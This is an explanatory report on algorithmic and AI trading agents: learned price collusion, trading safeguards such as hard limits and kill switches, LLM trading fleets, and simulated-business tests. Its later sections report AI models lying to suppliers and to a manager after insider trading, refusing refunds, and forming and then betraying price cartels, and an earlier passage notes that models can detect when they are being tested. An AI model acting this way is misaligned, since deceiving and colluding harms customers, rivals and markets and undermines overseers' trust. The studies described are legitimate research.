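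Goldstein considers this more worrying for regulators than the first result because it mainly harms stability. Prices swing further than the news justifies, so they reflect value poorly both as they rise and as they fall.

None of these strategies is new. Economists described collusion by price triggers in 1984, and regulators have long worried about speculators who push up a price and then sell. To that extent, human trading is still a fair guide to what learning systems do, contrary to the sceptical view. But nobody wrote these strategies into the programs, so a reviewer would not find them by reading the instructions.

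### Language models in the same market

Tran and Yu also gave the trading problem to language models, with instructions to maximise profit and no mention of collusion. None of them punished a rival that deviated. GPT-5.5 traded at close to the competitive level. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, hardly adjusted its orders to the amount of noise in the market. As a result, it looked highly competitive in one version and more restrained than a cartel in another, so its profits in either version are not evidence for or against collusion.

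Further training did not teach language models to punish in this market either. The even smaller Qwen3-0.6B trained by reinforcement learning against copies of itself. In one version of the market, it learned to order as many units as the number given for the asset's value. This brought it profits about 15% above the competitive level, as much as a cartel could make, but it placed the same orders when it had no rival.

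These results may not hold for stronger models. In the pricing game, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort fully matched a rival's 10% price cut, which no other untrained model did reliably. However, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Tran and Yu did not test leading models from companies other than OpenAI, and their trained models had far less practice than the Q-learners.

### From the laboratory to the market

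A common worry about experiments on people is that subjects behave differently because they know they are in a laboratory. Goldstein argues in a talk that this is unlikely with AI agents, since they "do not know the difference" between the laboratory and the real world. In the slides for that talk, Goldstein (2026) claims only that AI experiments are "less subject" to such concerns.

The argument is right about Q-learners, because those in the first paper received two past numbers and one current one, and their tables could not represent being in an experiment. But laboratory results can also mislead because the laboratory market differs from the real one, even when the programs cannot detect that they are being tested. A learner trained against one rival will apply the same table to a different rival, which may be why collusion broke down when an experiment moved learners to a new market.

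The argument fails by its own standards for LLM agents, because a language model can sometimes detect from a task's wording that it is being tested, and its behaviour depends on details that a Q-learner would never receive. Wang's models held more shares when given real company names. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, most of the trained models copied a "reference price" that the researchers had added to the prompt, and many models changed their prices relative to cost when the researchers multiplied all amounts of money by ten. An LLM trader that competes fairly in a test might therefore act differently, for better or worse, with a customer's account.

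Evidence from real markets would be more conclusive than another simulation, and the best comes from German petrol stations. *Learning to Charge More* cites a 2024 study which found that pricing software raised margins only in areas with more than one station. If it had done so just by forecasting demand better, stations without a local rival should have gained too. This suggests that the software weakened competition, but the comparison can't show whether the programs learned to punish price cuts or just followed their rivals' prices by a fixed rule. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on collusion among different language models, describes the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices as substantial.

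In securities trading there seems to be no documented case of programs learning to collude by themselves, though researchers can't see who uses which algorithm. Human traders have been suspected of collusion. Dou and colleagues cite research on Nasdaq market makers who avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar. If nobody quotes odd eighths, the gap between the buying and selling price can't be less than 25 cents.

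### The law looks for an agreement

American competition law generally requires an agreement between the parties, and investigators look for messages or other evidence of a shared purpose. This approach assumes that people find it hard to collude without talking. It also protects a trader who just chooses to place a small order, as traders are normally free to do. The pricing cases in American courts so far fit this pattern, according to *Learning to Charge More*.

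Q-learners exchange no messages and pursue only their own profit. Their owners may not have known that the programs would collude. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes the problem of whom to hold liable when no person intended the collusion. Hall would hold the manager responsible, but a manager can't prevent collusion without a way to detect it.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which implies a secret agreement and wrongdoing. He has a point about the timid programs, each of which would do better by competing harder. The objection is weaker for programs that punish, since cartels also use punishment to keep their members in line. In either case, what the behavior is called doesn't change how much other traders lose.

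Manipulation would be hard to prove for a similar reason. Unlike Sarao, who placed fake orders, the learning programs that built bubbles made real trades. A prosecutor would have to show what those trades were for, but a program's table contains only estimates of profit.

Language models leave written evidence, and some that ran simulated shops have openly agreed on prices. But their messages don't reliably show whether they are colluding. When Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders send each other one message per round, most proposed acting together, yet none reacted when another stopped cooperating. An investigator who relied on messages would suspect these traders and overlook the Q-learners, which punish deviation without sending messages.

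A test of behaviour would avoid that mistake. A regulator could put a firm's program in a copy of its market, force another trader to compete harder and check whether the program retaliates. When a program can't be copied, Tran and Yu suggest a replica of the market or comparisons across similar markets. But the test would miss harm that doesn't depend on retaliation. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that prices can rise without any threat, because a firm that installs a pricing program commits itself to the program's responses and its rivals can adapt to them. The test would also miss the timid programs in Dou's noisy market, which never retaliate. Other traders lost about 108 units of money a round to them, the same as they lost to the programs that punish.

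## Which safeguards have worked in trading?

Programs that keep prices favourable by holding back can pass every check that trading firms and exchanges normally run. Firms and regulators designed those checks to stop errors and crashes, and the checks have worked better for that purpose, though not consistently. Automatic limits that nobody could override have worked where firms set them low enough. Warnings that relied on somebody reading them have worked poorly. Exchange pauses helped end one crash and may have added to the confusion in another.

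### Testing before use

MiFID II, a European law on financial markets, has required "appropriate testing" of trading algorithms since 2018, but it doesn't define the phrase. *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) uses 189 interviews with people in the markets to study how firms prevent accidents. Min and Borch also visited Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people whose trading strategies come from a machine-learning system.

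Firms typically backtested a new strategy thoroughly, then traded it with small sums and increased them gradually. Starting small limits losses even when the backtest was misleading, because a strategy that would lose $1 million a day at full size loses about $10,000 a day at a hundredth of the size.

In 2018 Tyler Capital also hired an American law firm to simulate a disaster in which its strategies interacted badly and built up huge positions while its monitoring was broken. A mock lawsuit followed. Staff had to relax some of the firm's controls to make the disaster possible. The lawyers judged the protections "extremely strong", but the firm still tightened some of its monitoring. Min and Borch think Tyler Capital has probably gone further than most firms with its safeguards.

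Testing each of a large firm's systems separately can miss faults that appear only when the systems work together. In its *Final Notice* (2024), the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, criticised Citigroup's London arm for testing its trading systems one at a time and never following a trade through all of them.

### A $444 billion typing error

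On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London arm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. The order screen had one box for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

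The trader did check the total, but in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index's price. The price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1. The field displayed −58,000,000, which looked right to someone expecting 58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the true total.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later traced the orders through the bank's systems. Its *Final Notice* (2024) gives these figures, which don't add up exactly because of rounding.

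| What happened to the orders | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits stopped them at the order screen | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system refused them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic checks suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| No check stopped them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader cancelled everything after about 14 minutes. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

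The limits that stopped the first $248 billion were *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override. One of them rejected any single order above $2 billion, a limit far too high for this desk. The 291 orders that got past the order screen averaged about $670 million each, more than ten times what the trader had meant to sell in total.

Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket of orders. Its New York desk had had one since 2013, and by 2022 it rejected any basket above $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident. So would a rule that rejected any order for more than 95% of a share's average daily trading, but the London desk applied that rule only to orders that bypassed the bank's execution algorithms.

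Another check suspended sales of a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. The check suspended only eight of the orders. Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup lowered the threshold back to 5%, added the $4 billion basket limit and cut the limit on single orders to $250 million.

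The trader's choice of execution algorithm also limited the damage. The algorithm spread the sales over the rest of the day, which left time to notice the mistake. A faster algorithm could have sold far more in 14 minutes.

### Warnings that a person can click away

Citigroup's systems warned the trader in a window of 711 messages, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of the messages concerned hard blocks. The rest concerned *soft blocks*, which a trader may override, and the trader overrode them all with one click. One soft block was for baskets above $100 million, but it also needed the missing price, so it produced only a message that the basket's value could not be found.

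A final window then displayed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The trader, a trained professional, clicked "OK" and approved a sale more than 3,000 times too large.

The people who were supposed to watch the trading did no better. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about very large orders and passed none on. Its staff were calling other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team, whose software filtered out most of the alerts, sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

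This supports Breeden's doubt that a person could realistically approve every action an AI agent takes. If an agent proposes 200 trades a day and each takes a minute to check properly, its owner needs more than three hours a day. Well before that, the owner is likely to start approving trades without checking them. Approval may still be useful for rare, large actions, as long as code enforces a limit even when the person agrees.

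### The rules on hard limits

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The SEC adopted it in 2010 and first enforced it against Knight, which had not linked its limit to the program that sent the orders. In the European Union, RTS 6 requires firms to check orders automatically before sending them. Wang and Saxena, writing in late 2026, describe both rules as mandatory for conventional algorithmic trading.

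British regulators have their own rules on algorithmic trading. The FCA and the PRA together fined Citigroup about £62 million in a case that 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, describes as the PRA's first enforcement action under its rules.

The European law lets firms decide which controls are "suitable", and Min and Borch warn that a firm could formally comply without making markets much safer. Citigroup had hard limits, but it had set one too high and left out the most important one.

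It is hard to measure how often limits succeed, because orders stopped inside a firm are not reported in the news. Citigroup's case is valuable because investigators counted the successes as well as the failures. The hard blocks on single orders stopped 56% of the basket by value, even though their threshold was badly chosen and nobody at the bank knew about the error.

A limit can also lead to an accident if staff notice only part of what it stopped. In May 2018, a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The orders should have cancelled out. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent an order for two million shares with no limit on the price. Nothing offset it, so the price jumped. It fell back the next morning,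 and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

### Who presses the kill switch?

RTS 6 also requires a kill switch that can cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders, and the firms in Min and Borch's study generally had one. Banks may be less well prepared to stop AI models. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of American banks lacked either a kill switch for these models or a procedure for reporting their failures.

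A kill switch stops a trading program only once someone decides to use it, and that decision can be slow. In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the undersea cables that Tyler Capital used to monitor its trading in America. The trading program kept running because it was on a computer near the exchange outside Chicago. Staff learned from an automatic alert that they had lost their usual view of its orders. They took almost 30 minutes to call the right people together, try a slower monitoring tool, decide that it wasn't good enough and press the switch.

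That was cautious by industry standards. Firms routinely press the switch after heavy losses, but Tyler Capital had lost only the ability to monitor its program. Its staff would probably have moved faster if the program had been misbehaving. Even so, Knight lost most of its money in 45 minutes. Min and Borch conclude that careful people need automatic controls to back them up.

Firms can harm the market by protecting themselves. Many trading programs compare the fast price feeds their firms buy from each exchange with a slower public feed, and stop trading if the two disagree. During the flash crash of 2010, the New York Stock Exchange's public data arrived more than 20 seconds late for some shares. Many programs detected the mismatch and stopped trading, which took buyers out of a falling market. The rule was sensible for each firm, because a program with bad data may send bad orders. Regulators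 thought these withdrawals played no dominant role, but other researchers consider the late data a critical part of the crash.

Min and Borch suggest that exchanges could require market makers to stay in the market when prices fall. In the agreements they examined, the London Stock Exchange required market makers in derivatives to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and an Amsterdam exchange excused them during extreme volatility. But a stronger obligation would conflict with the kill switch, because a firm whose program has gone wrong should stop trading at once.

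### How exchanges pause trading

An exchange can avoid part of this problem by pausing trading for everyone at once. One afternoon in 2010, prices in the futures market began to recover soon after a five-second pause. According to Min and Borch, the New York Stock Exchange had already halted trading in some shares that afternoon, with no effect on the wider decline. This evidence comes from only one afternoon, and prices might have recovered without the pause.

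After the crash, American regulators introduced Limit Up-Limit Down, a safeguard for individual securities that was still in use in 2026. Gerig and Murphy (2016) describe how it worked in August 2015 in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*. Exchanges set a band around a reference price, usually the average price over the previous five minutes. For shares in large companies, the band was 5% either side of the reference price, or 10% in the first 15 minutes of the day. Trading stopped for at least five minutes if the lowest asking price stayed at the bottom of the band for 15 seconds, or if the highest bid stayed at the top for that long.

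A separate circuit breaker halts the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close.

### The morning of 24 August 2015

Both safeguards were seriously tested on Monday 24 August 2015, after share prices had fallen around the world. SEC staff studied the day in a research note, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the note's main findings. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, was down 7.8% within five minutes of the opening, but was back above its opening price by 9:40.

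The market-wide breaker did not operate, probably because the index it used as a proxy for the state of the market was out of date. The official index used prices from the exchange where each company has its main listing, and the New York Stock Exchange opened many shares late. By 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. The index still used Friday's closing prices for the others, so it fell by only 5.2%, while the shares in SPY had lost 8% at current prices.

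Exchange-traded funds (ETFs) had the worst trouble. Arbitrageurs can keep an ETF's share price in line with the value of its holdings only if they know what those holdings are worth. Global X, which runs such funds, describes traders as "flying blind" because dozens of shares had stopped trading. Many traders widened their spreads or withdrew. Some funds traded more than 40% away from the value of their holdings.

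Trading stopped in 302 of the 1,569 ETFs that Gerig and Murphy counted. One fund that held every S&P 500 company in equal amounts traded below $50, although its shares were never worth less than $71, according to the fund analyst Dave Nadig. Nadig also found that exchanges halted this fund ten times, as InvestmentNews reported in *Wild market volatility puts fresh focus on workings of ETFs*. For almost an hour, the fund traded only in bursts of 15 to 30 seconds.

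The evidence doesn't show that pauses caused most of this. More than 80% of the day's halts involved funds, according to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, so halts in the underlying shares can explain only part of the confusion. Late openings in New York also left traders without prices. Buyers had already become scarce, and in the first minutes ETF order books held over 90% fewer shares than usual. Gerig and Murphy found that the quarter of ETFs with the largest drop were five times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. Pauses were therefore partly a symptom of missing buyers, though repeated halts probably didn't encourage those buyers to return.

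Some halts came from a flaw in the reference price. If a security had no trade in its opening auction, exchanges used the midpoint between the first buying and selling prices. For example, a fund worth $100 might have a first buying price of $60 and a first selling price of $100. The midpoint is $80, so a 10% band allows trades only between $72 and $88. Buyers can't offer the full $100, so they queue at $88 and trigger a halt while the price is recovering. The exchanges' analysis found that most halts occurred in securities without an opening trade. An SEC document records that the exchanges changed the method in July 2016.

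The safeguard paused trading in hundreds of funds, some of them repeatedly. Meanwhile, shares in six of the 41 largest companies fell by more than 20% soon after they opened, but only one of the six triggered a pause.

### Four hundred agents and a false headline

A slower crash can happen without triggering a trading pause. Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which each LLM agent held 300 shares of a company, worth $100 each. The agents made a decision every four minutes, about as long as a popular open-source trading agent took to decide in the researchers' tests. They sold as often as three real language models had in earlier tests, and usually sold all their shares at once. With 400 agents, a false headline caused the share price to fall by at least 5% in every run.

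Wang and Saxena then added Limit Up-Limit Down and ran the market 300 times, with either 200 or 400 agents. The pause never started, because the agents' sales arrived over four minutes and the five-minute average fell along with the price. For example, if the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the average is $96.80. The band's lower limit is 5% below that, at $91.96, so the price is just inside the band. A sudden drop to $92 would have hit the lower limit at $95.

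The researchers also tried two safeguards outside the language model, which didn't have to wait for it to answer. An automatic halt blocked new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. Hard limits capped each agent's holding at 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. The table gives the average largest fall in price with 400 agents based on DeepSeek V4 Flash, both after a false headline and when someone else sold 220,000 shares in five minutes.

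| Safeguard | False headline | Somebody else's large sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| *No agents in the market* | 0.1% | 9.2% |

With both safeguards outside the model, the agents no longer caused or deepened crashes. With hard limits alone, 6% of runs still crashed, because agents could sell on the headline before they had lost anything.

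The limits worked because they stopped an agent from trading. When Wang and Saxena replaced them with stop-loss orders that sold the agent's shares after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents past the 3% threshold, and their sales pushed still more agents past it. Quant funds hurt one another in much the same way in August 2007, when they sold to stay within their risk limits.

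The simulation probably makes the safeguards look more effective than they would be in a real market. Its other traders buy more and more as the price falls below $100 and never run out of money, so the price recovers once the agents stop selling. In 2010 and 2015, real buyers disappeared. Every simulated agent also had the same halt, whereas some real brokers might not install it. The risk of a crash also depends on when the agents act. When each agent made decisions at its own interval, between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, but 600 agents did so in 97%.

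False alarms are another drawback of the halt. In a calm hour, it stopped 400 agents based on Gemini 3.5 Flash an average of 2.4 times, because their own purchases moved the price. A less sensitive threshold reduced the average to 1.5.

Published trading agents don't include such controls. Wang and Saxena examined the seven designs with an official code release and found none that enforced a loss or position limit outside the language model. One release lacked both the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes. In another, the only stop-loss was a number that the model wrote in its report. None of the seven could send an order to a broker, so whoever connects one to an account would also have to add the limits.

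The broker's checks under Rule 15c3-5 might not help. An agent that sells 300 shares at $100 places a $30,000 order, which need not exceed any credit limit because the agent's owner has the shares. The danger comes from 400 such orders within four minutes, possibly through different brokers.

### Cancelling trades afterwards

If every earlier safeguard fails, an exchange can cancel trades. This protects someone whose $40 share sold for a cent, but it is unfair to some of the people who helped by buying. Under the 60% threshold that Nasdaq used in 2010, a trader might have bought a $40 share for $15 and quickly resold it for $20. The exchange would cancel the purchase, which was 62.5% below $40, but not the sale, which was 50% below. The trader would then owe somebody a share and might have to buy one for $40, losing $20. A trader who fears this has good reason to stay out of the market during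 a crash, when buyers are most needed.

Limit Up-Limit Down is designed to prevent trades outside the price band, so fewer trades need to be cancelled. This also made its failures in 2015 less harmful, because investors in a halted fund may be frustrated, but they still own it when trading resumes.

### Records for investigators

Records can show which safeguard failed, although they cannot stop an order. Investigators could follow Citigroup's orders almost second by second and work out which missing limits would have blocked them. A 2013 German law required firms to tag their orders so that regulators could tell which algorithm had made each decision. Min and Borch cite research that found the law also gave firms' compliance officers more influence.

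Records help only if somebody acts on them. Citigroup's internal auditors reported serious weaknesses in its electronic trading controls in 2018 and 2021, and the PRA repeatedly raised concerns. The bank fixed most of the problems its auditors found during those years, but it still had no limit on basket size in London when the trader typed 58 million into the wrong box.

### What made these safeguards possible

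Several features of markets made these controls practical, and an AI agent that runs a business may have to work without them.

- Orders consist of numbers. Code can compare a price or a quantity with a limit, and can reject a $444 billion sale without knowing why anybody wanted it.
- A firm can send all its orders through one gateway, where a single check covers every program behind it. Citigroup weakened this advantage by applying different limits to different routes.
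- Exchanges deal with known firms. Regulators can therefore inspect a firm's controls before an accident and fine it afterwards.
- Prices normally arrive continuously, so an automatic halt can respond within seconds. When prices are missing, as they were in August 2015, even a well-designed breaker may not operate.
- Somebody has the power to pause everyone. A halt under Limit Up-Limit Down applies to every American share exchange and to trading elsewhere, so traders cannot escape it by sending their orders to another exchange.

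## How general-purpose AI agents behave when told to make money

Private customers already let LLM agents trade for them, and several companies have let agents run small businesses. An agent told to make money can fail its owner by being bad at the job, or by succeeding with methods the owner would never have approved. More capable models should make fewer ordinary mistakes, but their misconduct might get worse because they can find more ways to cheat.

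One way to tell these problems apart is by how the agent's behavior affected its profit. Behavior that lowered profit was probably a failure of skill. If it raised profit but the owner would still object to it, the agent successfully pursued the wrong goal.

### Two fleets of trading agents

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two large groups of agents that traded cryptocurrency in 2026. They work for DX Research Group, which built both systems, so they had an interest in a good result. But they report that neither group of agents showed any ability to predict prices, and they list three earlier findings of their own that they have retracted.

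In the first fleet, 3,505 agents traded their owners' real money for 21 days from 26 February. Every agent ran on the same open model, Qwen3-235B, and chose about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or wait. They traded 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value depends mostly on how popular they are. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit, and the median account ended with about half its money. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so an agent that moved all its money into a coin and out again 15 times would have lost half of it even if prices had not changed. The owners together withdrew 92% of what they had deposited, so the larger accounts, or a few big winners, must have done much better than the typical one.

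The agents also tended to buy the same coins. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought one coin, FEET, within an hour. Their portfolios also became more alike over the three weeks. Of all the coins held by an average pair of agents, the share that both held rose from 30% to 47%. One would expect this from copies of one model, but the agents also saw the same prices, and the record isn't enough to separate the two causes.

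The second fleet, which ran from June to August, had about 100 agents active at any time. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire. Most had paper accounts, with an imaginary $10,000 and live prices. Over four days in August, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% of trades by human customers of the same exchange. Over a week, 15% of the agents and 53% of the people had made money overall.

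The human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may overrepresent good traders. But the paper accounts also made the agents look better by filling every order at the current price, leaving out the regular payments that holders of perpetual futures make to one another, and closing failing positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have.

### Leverage that ignored risk

The second fleet's worst habit was using the same leverage no matter how much prices were moving. At a leverage of 5, a 20% fall in price uses up all the money behind a position, and the exchange *liquidates* the position (closes it by force) slightly before the price falls that far. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the price had been moving over the previous day, and found a median leverage of 5.0 in every group.

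Hourly price changes had a standard deviation of about 0.31% in the calmest group and about 1.75% in the most volatile. If the hourly changes are independent, the daily standard deviations are 1.5% and 8.6%, so a 20% fall in one day is a move of 13 standard deviations in the calmest group but only 2.3 in the most volatile. The exchange's simulator liquidated 0.7% of positions in the calmest group and 4.3% in the most volatile, and the median returns were −0.11% and −0.98%. This habit was a failure of skill, because the agents were supposed to make money and it lost them money.

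The owners were partly responsible, because leverage depended heavily on how they had set up their agents. Each owner chose a risk level from 1 to 5 with a slider, and each step up raised leverage by about 0.43. Differences between agents explained 60% of the variation in leverage. Agents that followed price trends and had the trading-frequency slider at its maximum held about 11% of the positions but suffered 62% of the liquidations.

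The agents' trades also depended on which assets they were shown. Before each decision, they saw a list that included the three assets that had risen most. They bought or shorted the third-ranked asset 290 times and the fourth-ranked one, which was not on the list, 160 times. Market conditions for the two were much the same, so the difference almost certainly came from where the programmers had cut off the list.

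Barton and colleagues conclude that settings and menus shaped behaviour more than the owners' written strategies did. The evidence on menus is strong, but the evidence on strategies is mixed. The 60% includes the effect of the written strategies, which also differed from agent to agent. When owners named a particular leverage in the text, the agents followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. When written demands for frequent trading conflicted with the frequency slider, agents in the first fleet followed the slider, but those in the second followed the text. A more cautious conclusion is that agents responded to specific numbers and to the options they were given, and that the menu determined much of what they did when the strategy was vague.

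Reminding the agents of the danger did not help. The developers told some of them to work out how far the price could move before liquidation and to state that distance before trading. The agents did so in 45% of cases but took positions of the same size. Those that stated the distance had 5.8% of their positions liquidated, against 1.2% for those that didn't, perhaps because agents with riskier plans were more likely to mention it. An instruction to keep 30% in cash had worked well in Wang's tests, probably because it told the agent what to do, whereas an agent can state a distance without changing its trade.

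Barton and colleagues recalculated the results as if every position had closed automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The average position improved by 0.39 percentage points, mostly because the early exits prevented liquidations, but none of the exit rules they tried would have made the fleet profitable. The calculation leaves out any effect of the exits on prices. That is reasonable for 100 agents with paper accounts, but stop-loss orders caused a crash in the simulation of 400 agents that all held the same share.

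One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. An OpenAI employee built another agent, Lobstar Wilde, and funded it with $50,000. Its instructions included the words "make no mistakes", but in February it tried to send a stranger a small tip and instead sent everything it had, by then about $250,000. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes this incident and compares the terms of platforms that offer trading agents to the public, including Robinhood and Coinbase. All of them make the customer bear any loss from an agent's bad decision.

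### Contests too short to measure skill

In the best-known public contest, Alpha Arena, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency under the same instructions. The first season lasted just over two weeks and ended on 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances.

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
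| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Luck could easily have produced a winner like this. Suppose six models with no skill hold cryptocurrencies whose returns have an annual standard deviation of 50%. Over 16 days, the standard deviation is about 10%, and a leverage of 5 raises it to 52%. The luckiest of six independent accounts would be up by 66% on average, three times Qwen's gain.

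According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often bet on falling prices, while Claude rarely did. But one fortnight tests these habits only once, and the ranking might have been different if prices had moved the other way.

Barton and colleagues ran identical trading instructions on schedules 15 minutes apart, and one version lost $88 while the other made $21. They also gave three models the same 416 recorded market situations and measured how far each decision fell short of the best one available. The average shortfall ranged only from 2.63% to 2.64%, although the most expensive model cost about 25 times as much to run as the cheapest. The recordings covered only seven days, so the test doesn't rule out differences over longer periods.

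Nof1 began a shorter follow-up, season 1.5, on 19 November 2025, according to the prediction-market site Struct. In May 2026 ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that the company was preparing a second full season, and that such contests tend to be short, perhaps because the models mostly lose money. If organisers stop when losses grow, the public record will contain many short runs and few long enough to show skill.

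### A simulated year with a vending machine

A trader's profitable misconduct is harder to spot than its mistakes, which soon appear in its account. In an early example from 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a trader in a simulated firm, put it under pressure to perform, and gave it an insider tip about a merger. GPT-4 often traded on the tip despite recognising that this was wrong, then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. The experiment covered only a few decisions by a model that is now long out of date. Newer models have had many more opportunities to misbehave in a simulated business that runs for a year.

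The San Francisco company Andon Labs gives each model $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. In *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the test, Andon Labs tells the agent that its evaluation depends "solely on your bank account balance at the end of one year".

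The balance is a proxy for how well the business is run, and it leaves out whatever the simulator doesn't charge for, such as a bad reputation. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average results from September and describes how the models got them.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs describes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
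| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected every cartel |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Some false statements clearly meet that standard. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied its old supplier's real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as the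 prices that supplier had charged.

These lies saved 35 cents on every can. Opus 5.5 understood the task and was good at this part of it, so the problem was its target and the limits on its conduct.

### Cartels between vending machines

In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. Each agent is still scored on its own balance. According to *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's tests for Anthropic, the instructions also include a threat to shut down agents that make too little money.

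In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed in a round of the arena. Сизов's *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a TechCrunch story, reports that Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14 once they had agreed.

Suppose customers want 90 bottles a day and nearly always choose the cheapest machine. If all three machines charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes a $19.50 profit. If Sol drops its price to $2.14, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60 until the others respond. In the simulation, Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it soon matched the lower price. Sol then complained to the simulated head office that Opus had broken the agreement and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus. The head office answered every message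 with the same automatic reply and never intervened.

Andon Labs later described earlier GPT models as examples of high scores without misconduct. That is hard to reconcile with this story, unless misconduct means only lying to suppliers and refusing refunds. However, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus broke 11 truces across all runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one.

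The other round, in June, was between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that only Fable 5 started price agreements. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In one run, Fable 5 first ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement with a rival that could pass as "market stabilization".

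In other simulated businesses, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This difference is only suggestive, because if the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose an agreement, but it also proposed agreements at a higher rate per email.

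Here, as in Tran and Yu's trading market, the agents' messages alone are a poor guide to what they do. Sol, for example, proposed a cartel and broke it almost at once.

### Does misconduct pay?

Refusing refunds saved very little money in the July arena. Over six runs, Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 in total, or about $1.40 a run, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655, or about $109 a run. The difference of about $108 a run is less than 2% of what either model had at the end. Sol still finished first in the round that the Japanese site TechFeed describes, with about $7,400, compared with about $7,000 for Opus 5 and about $3,200 for Kimi K3.

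Lies to suppliers are worth more. Claude World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount after telling one supplier that it was a loyal customer and bought from nobody else, when it had also ordered from competitors. But GPT-6 Astra, which didn't lie, made more money than any of the models that did.

Honesty may still reduce an agent's profits. Astra differs from Opus 5.5 in many ways besides honesty, and it might have made even more money if it had lied. A proper test would take one model and change only its willingness to deceive.

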